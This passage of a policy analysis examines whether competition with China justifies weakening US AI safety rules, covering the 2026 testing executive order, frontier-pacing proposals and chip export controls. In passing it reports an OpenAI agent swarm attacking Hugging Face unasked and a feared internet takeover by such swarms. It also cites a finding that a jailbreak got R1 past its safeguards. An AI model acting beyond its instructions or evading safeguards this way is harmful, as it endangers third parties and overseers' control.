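His argument is weakest where a danger will arrive from China anyway. Epoch AI recently had GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that it broke into six versions for about $1,000 each, working backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. If an American developer had blocked the same request, an attacker would only have had to wait for a Chinese company to release an open model that could do it, a delay of roughly four to eight months by the estimates above. A defender of the competition argument can fairly say that American safeguards delay misuse but rarely prevent it for good.

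But even a few months are valuable to defenders. Firefox's developers could use the warning to get fixes to users faster, and a laboratory that makes DNA to order could use it to tighten its screening. A short lead over China limits the benefit of an American safeguard, but it also limits what the country gains by giving the safeguard up. It would be inconsistent to value a few months' lead over China and dismiss a few months' protection from an attack.

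Loss of control is different. If an American company loses control of its system and a disaster follows, the harm does not depend on how soon a Chinese company could build the same system, so a rule that prevents the accident has its full value whatever China does. This makes the long-term danger the strongest part of Abiri's case, though he has the least direct evidence for it.

He gives much less attention to the harm of falling behind China. Vice President Vance has warned that if America paused, its people could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Arbel and Tokson recount. This seems far-fetched if the United States falls a few months behind in a continuing competition, because it could catch up, as China has kept doing. It is less far-fetched if one side gains a decisive advantage before the other can respond. Premise 5 depends almost entirely on which of these losses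 a speaker has in mind and whether the rule in question could plausibly cause it.

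## Federal model testing and calls to slow down

When developers fought state bills, they could combine the competition argument with complaints about fifty different sets of rules. In May 2026 the Trump administration drafted a national scheme for testing the most capable models before release. The complaint about differing rules did not apply to a single federal scheme, so its opponents had to argue that the testing itself would do harm.

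### The draft order

The White House was responding to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic had limited its release because it feared hackers would use the model against critical infrastructure. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026).

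Under the draft order, developers could give federal agencies access to a new model up to 90 days before releasing it. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have run classified evaluations. Security testers in industries such as finance and health care would also have had early access. According to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*, an earlier version would have required companies to take part, but officials made the scheme voluntary. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* noted that the leaked text stated that it created no licensing or approval requirement.

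Several developers already shared models with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, but its staff do not necessarily have the classified information needed to judge some risks (Kahn, 2026). Kahn also reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order.

Trump called off a May 21 signing ceremony for an AI executive order when some of the invited technology executives were already on their way. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) has a longer quotation, in which he also praised AI for creating jobs and said of the order, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." Trump gave competition with China as his own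 reason for stopping a rule, whereas Newsom did not mention China when he vetoed SB 1047.

### Who persuaded Trump

Trump's explanation is on record, but most accounts of what happened before it rely on people whom reporters did not name.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Trump feared that the order would harm the American lead | His own public remarks |
| David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called Trump that morning to object | *Politico*, citing an unnamed senior White House official; *The Washington Post* also reported a call |
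| Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called before Trump canceled | Unnamed sources in the *Post*; Musk and Meta deny it |
| Some companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14 | Press reports that name no company |
| Several chief executives could not attend the ceremony | Unnamed sources in Nextgov |

Musk wrote that the report was false and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterward. Both have an interest in denying that they persuaded Trump not to sign, but the *Post*'s sources may also have had reasons to blame them. By June, Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) was describing all three calls as fact without mentioning the denials.

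The evidence about Sacks is stronger. Officials had briefed him on the draft, and he first signaled that he could accept it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Late on May 20 he began to worry that a voluntary system would become mandatory in practice and that future administrations would abuse it. *Politico* reported that he told Trump the scheme would amount to a de facto licensing regime and slow down releases.

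### The argument without a patchwork

Sacks had some reason to worry about licensing. A week earlier Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had suggested reviewing AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. But the draft did not contain Hassett's idea. To apply premise 3, that a rule would slow American developers enough to matter, Sacks had to assume that officials would later make the voluntary test compulsory. A future president could pursue compulsory testing without Trump's order, though an existing testing system would make it easier.

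A full 90-day wait would use up a large part of the American lead, even with training under way. But 90 days was the maximum, and the developer could decline to take part. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former Senate adviser on AI policy, thought testing was a "reasonable idea" but warned that it could greatly reduce innovation and speed.

Canceling the order also did not stop the government from delaying models. The White House had reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, while applying less scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable in tests. Kahn called this a kind of ad hoc licensing. A written procedure with a time limit might have slowed Anthropic less.

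Officials also wanted the tests to find weaknesses before hackers or foreign governments could exploit them. Fear of China is therefore also a reason to support testing, because Chinese hackers are among the likely attackers. Trump spoke only about how testing might reduce the U.S. lead, so he never made the comparison premise 5 requires, between losing the lead and the harm the tests might prevent.

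### What Republican voters told pollsters

The day after the postponement, the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favored government safety testing of AI models before release, and 87% favored letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute is an advocacy group concerned about extinction from AI, so it had a stake in the result, and its head of US policy used the poll to argue for regulation. As Kahn reports the questions, neither mentioned slower releases or China, so the poll does not show how many Republicans would still want testing if they believed it would cause the United States to lose its lead.

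ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) cites polling in which about eight in 10 Americans, including a majority of Republicans, wanted more AI regulation. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had also signed a letter that week urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. This went further than the draft order, which gave the government no approval power.

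### The order Trump signed in June

Trump signed a shorter version on June 2. Developers may choose to give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), officials had until August 1 to design a classified process for measuring cyber abilities and to decide which models are covered. Like the May draft, the order rules out mandatory licensing.

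Tech Times described the 30-day period as a compromise between the two weeks that industry executives wanted and the 90 days that national security officials had sought. Citing an unnamed source in Axios, it credited Sacks with securing the shorter period. There is no public estimate showing why a voluntary 90-day period would endanger the US lead over China and a 30-day one would not, so the number looks like the result of bargaining.

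Trump came into office dismissing AI safety rules, but in his new executive order he asked companies to submit to tests. Cameron (2026) emphasizes this change in the headline *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Trump also asked for less than his own officials had proposed, which Mitchell (2026) emphasizes in the headline *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

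### Calls to slow down

Eight weeks later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers went further. In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, they asked Washington to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, meaning AI systems doing AI research (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026)). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for tools to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

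The letter's signatories acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Whether or not its rivals slow down, a lab keeps more customers and staff by continuing, so every lab keeps going even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

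In September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

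His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
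- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing would hand power to America's adversaries. In the essay he instead said he had rejected a pause then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He still worried about China, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

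Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead, and he hoped that a slowdown would buy "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. But if American companies slowed down by a year and Chinese companies did not, a lead of four to eight months would disappear. His plan therefore needs China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips and access to American models.

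### How companies and Trump responded

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. That same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

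Zuckerberg disagreed. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he had called in an August essay for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". ETV Bharat reported that in September he implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can delay one model on its own. It is weaker evidence that a company could sustain a long slowdown alone, because competitors would have more time to take its customers.

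Others objected to the companies setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection applies particularly to voluntary standards, because Anthropic's motives for supporting limits would matter less if lawmakers set them.

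Trump rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" he wrote in September, naming China as the main threat, and he told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His slogan is a simple version of premise 1, that leadership brings a large and lasting advantage. It leaves out how a country would win and whether the winner would still control the system it built.

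On September 29 he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit reported that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Amodei went further in November, proposing legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The last two would restrict development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines the proposal but still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei treats the proposed elements as a minimum and opposes broad preemption.

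| Company | Earlier position | Position by November 2026 | Does the change cover binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53; Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 | Slow the growth of capabilities; embedded evaluators | Yes, including limits on speed |
| OpenAI | Sought relief from state laws in 2025; Altman called prior approval "disastrous" | Pacing; embedded evaluators; mandatory national rules | Yes, though national safety rules need not limit speed |
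| Google | Sought preemption of state laws on frontier models | Hassabis supported Amodei's proposal; signed the accord | Only general support and a voluntary accord |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Sued over Colorado's AI act | Musk endorsed Amodei's essay; signed the accord | No, only voluntary steps |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; refused to sign the EU code | No need for a joint slowdown; signed the accord | No, only voluntary steps |

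OpenAI's position changed the most and Meta's the least. In 2025, OpenAI told the White House that China's progress was a reason to remove state rules, but by late 2026 it wanted binding national rules. This was partly a return to an older position, since Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023.

### Joint limits and the answer that China would not comply

The competition argument is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone. Even *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), which criticizes the race narrative, grants that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

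*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and his co-authors, builds on that worry. It argues that a race carries three dangers: the other side might win, fear of falling behind might cause a war, and either side might lose control of its systems. An American victory would prevent only the first. The paper argues that rivalry is therefore a reason to cooperate, since neither government benefits if the other loses control of a superintelligent system.

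Defenders of racing answer that America should get far ahead first. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of it to work on safety and then negotiate from a position of strength. Rendall and his co-authors reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China would accept American superiority without striking first. They also doubt that the current administration cares enough about safety to use the lead this way.

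The more common answer is that China would sign an agreement and cheat. Rendall and his co-authors accept that verification is a central problem, because AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build dangerous systems on widely available hardware, which inspectors would have trouble tracking. Proposals for an international AI agency face some of the obstacles that defeated early plans for international control of atomic energy.

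Still, verification does not have to be perfect to protect the American lead. If both countries agreed to develop AI at half their normal speed and China secretly continued at full speed, the United States would lose half a month of its lead for every month it failed to notice. A four-month lead would last eight months, and an eight-month lead 16 months. If inspectors found the breach within three months, the United States would lose at most a month and a half and could then speed up again. This estimate assumes that both countries normally progress at the same rate. If AI were already speeding up its own development, China could gain far more in three hidden months, so the agreement would be safest if made before then.

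Inspectors would also need access that both governments might refuse. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see how a company trains its models. American officials would probably not give Chinese inspectors the same access to Anthropic, or trust reports from evaluators Beijing had chosen. Monitoring chips and large data centers would reveal fewer secrets, but it would miss progress in algorithms.

The kind of agreement needed also depends on what each government would do if it trusted the other. If China would rather race while America slows down, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement needs penalties as well as inspections. If China fears losing control and would rather slow down when America does, the main obstacle is distrust, which inspections can reduce. People who say China would never comply are assuming the first case.

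Chinese statements do not show which case is right. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping supported AI development but called for strong regulation and oversight. On September 23, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked for a global framework based on consensus. China gave up little by making either statement. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, wrote that Amodei's call was an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei wants chip restrictions to continue during any slowdown, so Chinese officials have a reason to read his plan that way.

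ChinaTechNews also relays an argument that American rules would slow China even without an agreement. Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, partly because they are short of computing power. The analysis compares China to a water skier behind an American speedboat, who must slow down when the boat does. The comparison fits the copying of released models, but it fits less well where Chinese companies develop their own methods. And if China could only follow, the United States would not need to fear being overtaken.

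After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents (also described in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). Six months earlier, Trump had postponed a plan for voluntary testing of that kind because he feared it would help China.

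Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on the pace of development or a way to inspect each other's laboratories. Bessent also said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

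## Developers that back both safety rules and strict export controls

Since at least 2024, Dario Amodei has supported the chip restrictions that Bessent promised to continue, while also asking for safety rules on his own company's models. He agrees that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world and that American developers cannot simply stop. But he argues that restricting China's access to chips gives the United States enough room to regulate, whereas other companies have cited the rivalry with China as a reason not to.

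### How Amodei connects controls and safety

Amodei set out his entente strategy in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Democracies would build AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. They would also use AI to gain military superiority, and share its benefits with countries that supported them. Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, wrote that it was gaining support in national security, AI safety and technology circles. At this stage, Amodei's main reason for wanting democracies to lead in AI was to protect democracy, and he did not present their lead as a way to gain time for safety work.

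Three months later, Amodei (2025) argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's R1 strengthened the case for chip controls, though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year and that DeepSeek's model was roughly on that trend. Developers spend the savings on smarter models, so he expected the best systems to need more chips each year, and eventually millions. He thought DeepSeek had about 50,000. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that controls cannot stop a purchase of that size, but that a million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to smuggle.

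Amodei then wrote that if China gets millions of chips, both countries will have very powerful AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses (quoted in Hugging Face's *Why we (don't) need export control*). If it doesn't, only the United States and its allies will have such systems, at least for a while. In the passage 404 Media quoted, he wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help to build better ones. This is the strongest form of premise 1, that leadership brings a large and lasting advantage.

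Amodei connected export controls to safety in the ChinaTalk interview in February 2025. The host asked how someone who had warned about racing came to support export controls. Amodei brought up the objection to American safety bills that China will jump ahead if America slows down, and said, "That argument is absolutely correct." But a country can also stay ahead by holding its rival back, which leaves more time for care than speeding up does. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.

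Amodei accepts most of the competition argument's premises but tries to change one of the facts behind it. Chip controls are meant to make premise 2, that China is close enough to take the lead, less true. A rule that delayed American developers by a few months would then no longer put the lead at risk.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the lead a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. He thought this allowed only "a slight moderation" in pace, and that substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". By September he was calling for a slowdown. The measured lead had not grown much in those eight months, so he changed his position because his view of the danger had changed.

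### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's submission for the AI Action Plan, in March 2025, was more specific about chips than OpenAI's. Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to:

- ban sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for that market;
- require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips;
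- lower the limit of 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, that buyers in most countries could order without a license;
- give more money to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls;
- restrict exports of certain model weights.

The H20 was weaker than the H100 for the first stage of training, but its large amount of fast memory made it good at generating text. Developers now improve their models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts, so a chip that generates text quickly also helps with training.

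In the same submission, Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build the classified computing systems needed to test foreign and domestic models for dangerous abilities. It wrote that developers "like Anthropic" should have to run such tests if evidence showed critical risks to national security. To support this, it cited its own finding that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was clear. OpenAI had also offered testing, but in exchange for relief from state laws.

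Anthropic would have profited from some of its other requests, which were much like OpenAI's. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and faster permits, and it asked the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it.

In April 2025 Anthropic commented on Biden's diffusion rule, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* described as the most comprehensive American attempt yet to regulate access to computing power worldwide. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) estimated that by 2027 countries using older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. It wanted to keep the rule's three tiers but let middle-tier countries buy more chips if they signed agreements against smuggling. Two weeks later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

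That July, Anthropic welcomed most of the finished AI Action Plan but objected to the administration's decision to allow H20 sales again. It also asked for a national transparency standard and opposed blocking state laws if Congress failed to act. "Far from slowing innovation," it wrote, safety protections help the company build better systems. That is plausible for the light duties in laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, so those laws don't depend on chip policy. A lead over China matters for rules that make a developer wait, since those do slow it down.

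Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed both safety rules and tighter restrictions on China on November 30, 2026. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Officials could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety. On China, he wanted to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, end remote access to data centers, and act more firmly against distillation.

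### How much time the lead would buy

In its policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic estimated that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation might secure the lead it wanted, 12 to 24 months by 2028. It estimated the current lead at several months or more.

That target is ambitious. Suppose the American lead was six months in mid-2026, the middle of the best-supported range, and that American developers keep a steady pace. Chinese developers would fall 12 months behind by mid-2028 only if they made just 18 months of progress in those 24 months, three-quarters of the American pace. To fall 24 months behind, they would have to slow to a quarter of it. Since Epoch AI's series began in 2023, the gap has averaged seven months and has not clearly widened, even though controls were in force throughout.

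Anthropic replies that Chinese companies kept up by using smuggled chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models. It cites a federal case in which prosecutors charged three people, including a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that the controls took full effect only in October 2023, and that they limit China's total computing power more than they limit any single project. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean that the record so far cannot show whether well-enforced controls would widen the gap. The figure of 12 to 24 months is therefore a forecast.

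A lead over China would not slow down American companies competing with each other. If Anthropic spent six months on safety and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI, and another American company could still build a dangerous system by the same date. Amodei answers that companies in democracies "can all be brought under the same law". His argument therefore depends more on safety rules than on chip controls, because controls alone would lengthen the lead without requiring companies to use it carefully.

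For three years, American developers led Chinese developers by about seven months, and Congress never required them to use any of that time for safety. Trump cited the lead as his reason for postponing a voluntary testing scheme. A politician who values the lead for its own sake will see a safety rule as a loss, however long the lead is. Anthropic can fairly reply that a closer race would be worse, since governments afraid of falling behind are even less likely to regulate. The new calls for deregulation after R1's release support this argument.

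Anthropic has voluntarily slowed down a little. InfoCom reports that it moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Anthropic also planned to try a 14-day wait before using a finished model for research on later ones. That is a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, as one would expect if waiting longer would put a company behind competitors that don't have to wait.

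Amodei's two reasons for wanting a lead also conflict. In the DeepSeek essay, he values a lead because it might become permanent once AI systems improve themselves, and in the later essay, because developers can use it up by pausing. A country that pauses just as self-improvement begins gives up some of its advantage, but if it doesn't pause, it takes the risk that the lead was meant to reduce. Amodei thinks a large enough lead would let a country pause and still keep some of its advantage, which is possible, but nobody knows how large it would have to be.

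### Whether controls push China toward its own chips

Nvidia has long argued that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei's. When ChinaTalk's host raised this, Amodei conceded that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030.

The disagreement is therefore partly about when powerful AI will arrive. Slowing China for a few years could be decisive if it arrives by 2030, but if it takes until 2040, the United States may have given up a large market and helped create a competitor for little benefit. Many supporters of chip sales do not expect AI to change the balance of power that soon, so they and Amodei can agree about Huawei's prospects and still disagree about export controls.

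Anthropic also denies that export controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. China began its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the controls. The company cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027, and says China cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. Washington allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200, and Beijing restricted its import to favor domestic processors. This is good evidence for Anthropic's claim that selling chips would not end China's pursuit of its own. But Beijing may have learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers, in which case lifting them would not undo the effect. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic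 chips dominated the Chinese market by August.

### Whether the language of rivalry prevents agreement

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and wrote of an "existential imperative" to keep the Chinese Communist Party from leading in AI. He also wrote that he admired the Chinese people and that they would suffer most from AI-enabled repression.

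Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) also carried the *Global Times* attack on his September essay. State outlets have their own reasons to attack an American critic, so their reaction does not show what Chinese officials would accept in private.

The more serious problem is that Amodei would keep the chip controls during a joint slowdown, so China would be agreeing to slow down while remaining behind. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but not if it treats the controls as permanent.

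Anthropic thinks talks are more likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it more influence. Amodei told ChinaTalk that American delegations had found little Chinese interest in AI safety, and that two rival powers would not give up such a technology without compelling evidence of danger. He said he did not simply want to "crush our adversaries". In the long run he expected some kind of international governance, which he hoped the United States would negotiate from a position of strength.

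Events in late 2026 do not settle whether export controls make it harder for the United States and China to agree on limits to AI development. On November 16, the Trump administration announced new limits on Chinese access to American chips. China's foreign ministry called them "economic coercion", but Xi still met Trump three days later. Neither government announced any limit on developing AI.

### Why the same race leads to opposite advice

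At a summit in September 2025, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* reported that others at the event drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measured success by market share, which favors selling more chips abroad, including to China. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip maker AMD, agreed that the government should control the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity to get American technology "out into the world". Axios remarked that people can use the race to support almost any position.

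Supporters of beating China in AI disagree about what that means. David Sacks wants the world to run on American technology, so he sees a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips as a customer Huawei has lost. Amodei wants democracies to have the most capable models, and he thinks the same purchase adds to China's ability to train a competitor. The sale could have both effects, and which matters more depends on how soon powerful AI arrives and whether customers who buy American chips this year will still need them in five years.

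| | What counts as winning | Advanced chips for China | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Democracies have the most capable models | None, and no chipmaking tools or remote access | Sells models that compete with Chinese ones; buys chips |
| OpenAI | The best models, and allies that build on them | Keep the controls; supply many more friendly countries | Sells models; wants data centers abroad |
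| AMD | American technology in wide use | Some, but not the most advanced | Sells chips |
| Nvidia | American technology in wide use | Sell them | Sells chips |
| Krishnan and Sacks | Market share | Some sales help | Both came from technology investing |

OpenAI's position falls between those of the other developers. In 2025 it supported chip controls on China, as Anthropic did, but it also cited competition with China when it asked for wider chip sales to other countries and relief from US state rules. It has since moved closer to Anthropic by supporting binding national rules.

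If Sacks is right, Chinese companies that can buy American chips should keep depending on them, but Beijing's import restrictions are evidence against that. If Amodei is right, tighter controls should widen the gap between American and Chinese models, which has not clearly happened yet. So far, neither side has much reason to be as confident as it sounds.

### Chip sales to China at the end of 2026

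Washington has gone back and forth on export controls. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January, the Commerce Department began judging applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, independent US laboratories had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

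In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, although most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of the chip family that includes the H200 for the quarter that ended on October 25. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 100,000 chips at roughly $23,500 each, the price implied by Anthropic's $40 million for 1,700 of the older H100s. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the waiting chips as sales, or the estimate of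 600,000 is too high.

US checks on buyers also look weak. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a *New York Times* investigation into one approved buyer, New Matrix. Reporters found an empty building at the company's address, and its owners had ties to an investment firm under US restrictions.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of the sales, had left as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. That executive used to run Megaspeed, a computing company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China, according to Global News' *Trump administration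 moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

The administration's new rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers will need a license to sell to data centers that give Chinese customers large amounts of computing power, roughly the equivalent of 330 advanced Nvidia chips. They will also need a license to export chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also formally rescinds Biden's diffusion rule.

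The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. The House passed such a bill in January, but the Senate had not acted. WilmerHale also notes that the rule would take effect only on official publication, which had not happened by November 18.

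Anthropic had asked for limits on remote access six months earlier, but that does not show the company influenced the rule. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the timing to the controversy over Huang.

### The charge of self-interest

Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to benefit the companies they govern. The Decoder reported in early 2026 that critics accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the host told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission "all marketing".

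Chip controls are the easiest part of Anthropic's program to explain by self-interest. They hold back Chinese developers whose cheap or free models compete with Anthropic's Claude. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) makes this point about all the large American laboratories, which are warning of risk just as Chinese open models erode their commercial advantage. Anthropic also buys a lot of computing power, so it gains if Chinese companies cannot bid for the same chips. It loses little if Nvidia sells less, and it also runs its models on chips from Amazon and Google.

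Amodei's idea of sharing AI's benefits with China fits the same pattern. He told ChinaTalk that American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for work such as drug development, while blocking questions about weapons. He preferred this to selling chips on security grounds, because a company can cut off access to a model but cannot take back a chip. But under this arrangement, Nvidia would lose a market and companies like Anthropic could gain one.

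Warnings about Chinese open models are harder to dismiss, even when the company making them has a commercial reason to do so, because government tests support some of them. Anthropic cites CAISI's finding that one version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested.

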